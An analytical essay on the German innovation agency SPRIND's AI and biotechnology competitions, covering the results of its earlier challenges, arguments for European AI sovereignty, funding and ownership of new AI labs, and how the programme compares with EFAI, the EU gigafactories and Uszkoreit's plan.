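Microorganisms digest waste with enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions. A bacterium may have an enzyme that breaks down a certain plastic, but far too slowly for a factory. A typical enzyme is a chain of about 300 amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. Changing any two of those amino acids gives about 16 million variants, and a laboratory can test only a tiny fraction of them. An AI model trained on a few hundred results can suggest which variants to try next. It is often harder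 to then get a microorganism that did well in a flask to work in a large tank with dirty and variable waste.

In 2023 SPRIND offered €40 million for ways to make new products from waste with biotechnology, and in October 2026 it named EveryCarbon the winner of this Circular Biomanufacturing Challenge. The new Challenge has nearly the same goal and differs mainly in its emphasis on AI. The reviewers who examined SPRIND in 2025 warned it against doing ministries' ordinary work for them. This Challenge seems a better fit than most, because it continues something SPRIND had already chosen to do. It would be easier to justify if the new teams could build on what the earlier ones learned about large tanks.

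SPRIND also plans a programme for AI in medicine, called Recoding Medicine. European hospitals and research institutions hold large collections of scans, patient records and genetic data, but AI researchers often cannot access them, and the institutions have little time or incentive to prepare the data for others. The programme would pay for usable datasets, AI tools and benchmarks, and aim to show that they have economic value. SPRIND presents it alongside the two Next Frontier Challenges, but counts only those two as active.

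### What became of the earlier competitions

SPRIND's older competitions in computing and AI should be the best guide to what the new ones will produce, but the agency publicises the launch of its competitions much more than their results. Its English press page lists 22 press releases since 2020, and only one headline announces a competition winner.

Fly4Future, a Czech drone company, won SPRIND's first Funke, or competition, for drones that fly without a pilot. SPRIND called for participants in December 2023, ten teams qualified in April 2024, and the winner was known by September. Seven teams met for the final of the second edition at a German air force base in Erding in late August 2026. The Funke worked well as a quick way to compare drones under the same conditions, but winning it doesn't show that a company can sell its drones, which is the harder test for SPRIND.

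Much less public information is available about the New Computing Concepts Challenge, which looked for alternatives to conventional processors. SPRIND launched it on 29 July 2022, together with a Challenge on long-term energy storage. It later issued press releases about the six storage teams and the four that reached the final, but none about the computing teams. The Challenge may still have produced good research, but SPRIND now asks the public to trust it with much larger sums for computing, so it ought to publish an account of who took part and what they achieved.

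In November 2024 a SPRIND jury chose the participants for a competition on "digital deception". This was evidently the competition on detecting deepfakes, which are images, recordings or videos that AI has generated or altered to seem real. A detector that learns the typical flaws of today's image generators may miss pictures from next year's, so a high score in a single test is weak evidence that it will keep working. SPRIND (2026) still listed deepfake detection among its AI topics for investors in April, but it has issued no press release about a winner.

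Composite Learning is a SPRIND Challenge on training one AI model across computers in different places. Large models normally need a data centre full of similar chips, which few European companies can afford. In February 2025, SPRIND announced seven teams that would each receive up to €530,000 for the first year to develop a method that could use scattered and dissimilar machines instead (SPRIND, 2025).

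The main obstacle is communication. Suppose several sites each train a copy of a model with 10 billion weights, stored at two bytes each. One full exchange is then 20 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds over a connection of one gigabit per second. Exchanging the weights after each of 100,000 training steps would take about 185 days. If the sites train separately for 500 steps at a time, the exchanges take only about nine hours in total, but the copies diverge in the meantime, and combining them can produce a worse model. If the sites have different hardware, fast computers also have to wait for slow ones unless the method gives them different amounts of work.

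The jury was due to review the results in January 2026. SPRIND planned to pay up to €520,000 over nine months to each team that advanced, and up to €600,000 more to each team that reached the third stage in October. SPRIND's news page had no headline about either decision by early November.

A team that completed all three stages could receive €1.65 million, about one-sixteenth of what a Next Frontier AI finalist can get. A disappointing result would therefore be weak evidence about the larger programme, but a good one could help that programme directly, because AI teams without their own data centre would be obvious first users.

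## The argument for new European AI labs, and the objections

SPRIND defends Next Frontier AI as a step towards AI sovereignty, the ability of a country or of Europe to build, run and control important AI systems without depending on foreign suppliers. Nobody fully meets that standard, since even the American labs mostly use chips that a Taiwanese company makes with Dutch machines. The argument for Next Frontier AI therefore depends on which dependencies Europe most needs to end, and whether three new companies could end them.

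### Control over models, computing power and companies

Different organisations can control an AI model, the computing power used to train it and the company that develops it. A hospital that downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own server controls the model. Nobody abroad can switch it off, though the hospital still needs the Chinese developer for a better version. A German start-up that trains a model in an American company's data centre also controls its model, but it doesn't control the computing power and could lose access to it. DeepMind has done outstanding research in London for years, but Google owns the company and decides who may use the results.

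German public bodies often apply a less strict standard than full independence. Kompetenzzentrum Öffentliche IT's *Digitale Souveränität und grosse Sprachmodelle in der Bundesverwaltung*, a study of language models in the federal administration, uses three goals: the ability to switch suppliers, the ability to shape the technology, and influence over suppliers. A ministry that can replace one American model with another within a week does well on the first goal, but switching won't help if the US government restricts both models.

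Bundesbank board member Köhler-Geib, federal cybersecurity office head Plattner and Hesse's digital minister Sinemus set a more economic goal in *Impuls zur Stärkung digitaler Souveränität in Deutschland und Europa* (2026). They argue that digital sovereignty will largely decide where companies create value in future. Freedom to switch between foreign suppliers does little to bring that value to Europe, which would need successful AI companies of its own.

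SPRIND cares most about models and companies. In early web copy for the programme, it said it would try to negotiate bulk deals with European computing providers, but it lets teams use American ones because "the goal is to make the labs win, not an ideology". This is sensible for a two-year competition, but it means a winner could own an excellent model and still depend on an American company to run it.

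### What Laguna has said

The detailed case for the programme comes mostly from Jano Costard and Johannes Otterbach. Rafael Laguna's own public remarks are broader.

In *Welcome inside*, an interview from SPRIND's early days, he described the agency's mission as turning research and inventions into new companies or even industries. His campaign for the Freedom Act showed that he wants the state to fund risks that private investors avoid and then leave the details to people outside the ministries. He also wrote an essay, "We can still be world champions", with Thomas Ramge, who hosts SPRIND's podcast. According to SPRIND, the essay argues that Germany's position as an innovative nation is not so bad, but that its innovation system needs a boost in at least three areas. He and Ramge discussed technological independence in a January 2026 podcast, which SPRIND (2026) advertised by asking how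 Europe could become more resilient "and not just talk about it".

Leipziger Zeitung's *Will translation in the future be purely a machine job* (2025) quotes Laguna, whose parents were translators, as saying at SPRIND's courtyard festival in September 2025 that translation no longer existed as a job, except perhaps for literature. He was exaggerating, but the remark shows how much he expects AI to change. If AI replaces whole occupations, some of the money that European companies now pay in wages will go to AI suppliers, and it will matter much more where those suppliers are.

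Laguna thinks Germany has a good chance of catching up internationally in AI, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Experte sieht Chancen für Deutschland, bei der KI international noch aufzuholen* (2026). This seems to conflict with his agency's programme, in which applicants are told not to try to catch up, but "catch up" may be the broadcaster's wording.

### Is it dangerous to depend on foreign models?

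SPRIND's case for new European AI labs starts with "strategic dependency" in industry, healthcare, public administration and security. *Frontier AI initiative*, an analysis by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), lists more specific risks of relying on American or Chinese providers: data theft, restrictions on service and unfavourable terms of trade. For instance, a carmaker might build its software development around one American model and then face a much higher price or an export ban.

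SPRIND's *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?* also makes a cultural argument. It says that "Frontier AI encodes values and power" and that Europe gives both away if it relies on models from elsewhere. The argument is convincing about power but weaker about values, because a lab's location doesn't determine how its models behave. European labs would train on much of the same text as American ones, and the EU can already regulate foreign models sold in Europe.

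*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), a paper by a group of experts, proposes a cheaper answer to the danger. It concentrates on guaranteed access to foreign frontier AI, because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. The experts contributed in a personal capacity and took no money or editorial direction from companies or governments, although a few people from industry commented on drafts.

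A contract with an American lab binds the lab but not the American government. Europe would also need something to offer in return for a guarantee. A European lab would improve Europe's bargaining position even if its models were somewhat worse, since it's harder to threaten a customer who has a decent alternative.

That is a good argument for a fallback, but a fallback doesn't need three labs at the frontier. A European model a year behind the best could keep hospitals and ministries running in a crisis. In normal times, though, most companies would buy the better American model, and the European lab would have trouble earning enough to keep up. SPRIND avoids this problem by aiming for labs that customers would choose even without a crisis, which is much harder.

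### Leapfrogging

SPRIND's strategy of leapfrogging, or backing what may replace today's AI methods, relies on the idea of an S-curve. A new technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches its limits. By then, another technology may have started its own S-curve. SPRIND compares today's AI to the combustion engine, and the AI it hopes to fund to the electric drive.

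Costard's case for this is that labs that copy what the leaders did five years ago will end up "five years behind", as he said when SPRIND announced the ten teams. European labs would also have less money for the same work, so they would lose on both cost and speed. The bet, as The Next Web explained it, is that early expertise should count for more than capital when a new method takes over.

According to SPRIND's website in February 2026, teams could still "optimize and scale" the best existing designs if they had a credible path to the frontier. SPRIND narrowed the criteria in its final call, which excluded projects that mainly did this.

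One objection is that the leading labs' models are still improving fast, with little sign of slowing, and the labs keep finding ways to extend their existing methods. Otterbach told SPRIND that he wants to move beyond both language models and reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. But reasoning models were a major advance, and a leading lab built them on top of its existing language models, so the next advance could easily come the same way.

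Rich labs can also adopt a good idea from elsewhere. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to build ChatGPT before Google had a comparable product. This is encouraging for SPRIND because it shows that a newcomer can beat a much richer company, but OpenAI did it with Google's idea and billions of dollars from Microsoft. A start-up in Tübingen may be first with an idea, as Google was, and still lose to a competitor that makes better use of it.

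Even the tenfold improvement that SPRIND asks of its teams may not protect them for long. CFG puts the growth in the cost of developing frontier models at 3.5 times a year. If a tenfold gain in efficiency is worth as much as ten times the money, a lab whose spending grows at that rate can match it in about 22 months:

3.5<sup>*t*</sup> = 10, so *t* = ln 10 / ln 3.5 ≈ 1.84 years

The Challenge itself lasts 24 months. The calculation is rough, and spending can't grow that fast forever. A new method might also do things the old one couldn't do at any level of spending. But a team whose only advantage is efficiency will have to turn that advantage into a product quickly or keep its method secret. SPRIND asks its teams to find "technical secrets", but secrets are hard to keep in a field where researchers often change employers.

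The bet looks better in fields where the leading labs are less far ahead. Otterbach's examples include robots that can move between production lines, AI for discovering drugs and materials, and thousands of small models that work together. European manufacturers have machines and data that an American lab can't easily get. A company could do very well in these fields without matching the leading labs' general-purpose models, but it would fall short of what SPRIND has promised.

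With €125 million, SPRIND is still right to try to leapfrog today's AI models. That sum is too small to make a difference in a race to build larger versions of them, but if it funds ten unusual ideas, one might prove valuable.

### Talent, capital and the 2026 funding rounds

When SPRIND announced the programme, it wrote that "Europe has world-class AI talent – but almost no home-grown frontier labs". The usual explanation is that European investors are smaller and more cautious than American ones. SPRIND adds that researchers with a good idea lack help with everything else a lab needs, including computing, engineering and contracts. Otterbach calls this the missing "development layer" between Europe's research and its use of AI.

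Several large funding rounds have since complicated the story about capital:

| Company | City | Amount raised in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Paris | over $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | London | $1.1 billion |
| Recursive Superintelligence | London | $650 million |

According to SPRIND, these were the largest early-stage funding rounds Europe had seen. They total at least $2.75 billion, roughly twenty times the Challenge's budget.

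Otterbach takes them as proof that the plan is feasible. He said the three companies had "shattered the myth" that Europe can't raise billion-dollar rounds in AI, but that Europe needs thirty such companies. A sceptic could reply that if private investors will pay this much, taxpayers don't have to. AMI Labs works on world models, which several of SPRIND's teams are also developing, so private money is already going to one of the programme's main ideas.

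Both sides are partly right. Investors backed AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence largely because of their founders' exceptional records. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, was Meta's chief AI scientist, and David Silver, who founded Ineffable Intelligence, led famous work on game-playing AI at DeepMind. Their funding rounds are weak evidence of whether an unknown university team could raise even €3 million for an equally strange idea. Public money is more useful to such teams than to founders who could have raised the money anyway.

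SPRIND encourages its teams to take private investment before, during and after the Challenge. If SPRIND published how much each team had raised before joining, the value of its funding would be easier to judge.

The funding rounds weaken the claim that Europe's main problem is a lack of capital. Otterbach has shifted his emphasis accordingly, from getting these companies funded to having European majorities among their owners.

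### Who would pay, and who would own the labs?

SPRIND wants each of its three winners to raise €1 billion from a mix of venture capital, large companies and public sources such as the European Investment Bank. Together, the winners would need more than AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and Recursive Superintelligence raised in total, and all three would need it at about the same time.

Public investors could help. The Next Web reported that the European Investment Fund is raising €15 billion, which it hopes will lead to up to €80 billion of investment in growing companies. Three billion euros would be a fifth of the €15 billion, or about 4% of the €80 billion, and AI labs would have to compete for it with every other kind of company.

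SPRIND wrote in February that "we haven't done our job" if the winners don't have "a very high-probability path" to such a round by the end. By that standard, three good companies with €100 million each would count as a failure. This seems too harsh, since the people running most public research programmes would be delighted with that result.

A billion euros may also buy less than SPRIND expects. If costs keep growing at the rate CFG gives, €1 billion in autumn 2028 will cover about the same share of a leading model's cost as €80 million did two years earlier. The winners would then need their new methods to be cheaper than existing ones.

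Keeping the labs European is a separate problem. Google bought DeepMind, and the American chipmaker AMD bought Silo AI, a Finnish company. The Next Web also counts Aleph Alpha's partnership with Cohere among Europe's losses to American buyers, although Cohere is Canadian.

SPRIND takes no shares in return for its Challenge money, so founders keep more of their company at first. But SPRIND also gets no vote if they later decide to sell.

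The large round would then change who owns the company. Suppose investors value a lab at €1 billion before they put in €1 billion. The new investors will own half of it. If they are all American, one more round will probably end the European majority. If strong results raise the starting value to €3 billion, the same investment would buy only a quarter, and the lab would have a much better chance of staying European-owned.

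A team must have its headquarters in Europe or Israel to get funding, but SPRIND's May 2026 presentation to applicants contains no rule against a later sale or move, though the contracts might restrict either. SPRIND can make a team license its results to others only if the team fails to use them commercially, and only for three years after the contract ends. An American company that bought a lab and sold its products would therefore be unlikely to face this requirement.

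SPRIND could protect European control better by investing in the winners' later funding rounds. According to SPRIND's *Who's behind this?*, the agency often does this after a Challenge. Even a small shareholder can negotiate a veto over a sale. The German government can also review foreign takeovers of AI companies, but that helps only with the three German teams. With a very strict rule, investors would pay less for the companies because they couldn't sell them freely.

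### EFAI, the gigafactories and the Uszkoreit plan

SPRIND's programme is one of several European plans for advanced AI, and the smallest:

| Plan | Money | Legal form | Route to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next Frontier AI | €125 million, then €1 billion per winner from investors | Private companies | New methods that make up for having less money |
| EFAI | Over €1 billion in initial funding | Non-profit lab with public and private partners | Open research without pressure to sell products |
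| AI gigafactories | €10 billion public and €20 billion private | Public-private partnerships | Enough computing power to train large models in Europe |
| Uszkoreit plan | €50 billion | Unclear | Spending on the scale of the leading labs |

**EFAI**, the European Future AI Initiative, is the newest. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026, as the Élysée announced in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The governments contribute time on public computers. Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). The lab should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

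Like SPRIND, EFAI wants to explore new designs such as world models. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news report, puts its computing time at 100 million hours a year on AI chips. If that is right, EFAI will have the equivalent of about 11,400 chips running day and night, which is plenty for testing new ideas but not for matching the largest labs. The private pledges come to €160 million a year. CFG, citing the research group Epoch AI, expects frontier training to require a billion-dollar budget from 2027.

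CFG argued for a non-profit in its analysis of an earlier Franco-German plan, which looks like EFAI's forerunner. It said that researchers who don't have to release products can take bigger risks, and that private investors can take over once an idea works. CFG also warned about vague goals, espionage and slow decisions by consensus, which are all dangers for a lab backed by seven governments. The earlier plan was due to launch in the first quarter of 2026, so if EFAI is the same project, it will start work a year late.

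There is no clear sign yet that SPRIND has a role in EFAI, but EFAI launched only three days ago. Germany is a founding member, and the two programmes would fit together fairly well. SPRIND will drop at least four teams in February 2027, shortly before EFAI is due to open, and some of their researchers might join EFAI. But EFAI could also compete with the remaining teams for staff. Open research also has a drawback for sovereignty, because American and Chinese labs can use it too.

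The **gigafactories** are meant to supply computing power. In July 2026, the EU opened bidding for up to seven of these data centres, each with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips and about four times as powerful as the EU's largest data centre today. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, reported that only about €1 billion of the planned €30 billion had been committed, and that the chips would come from America. SPRIND's winners could be good customers for the gigafactories, but only if the data centres are ready when the winners need them. Without European labs to use them, Europe might build expensive computers and rent them to foreign companies.

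Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the inventors of the transformer, wants to build a European AI with his own team. He puts the cost at €50 billion, partly to pay for data centres that are quickly available, according to *KI-Pionier Uszkoreit will europäische KI bauen* (2026). This is 400 times the budget of the Challenge. Uszkoreit takes the cost of competing with the leading labs more seriously than SPRIND does, but his plan would also put that whole sum behind a single team. SPRIND can be wrong about nine of its ten teams and still succeed, whereas a government that had put €50 billion into one lab could hardly let it fail, even if someone else had found a better method.
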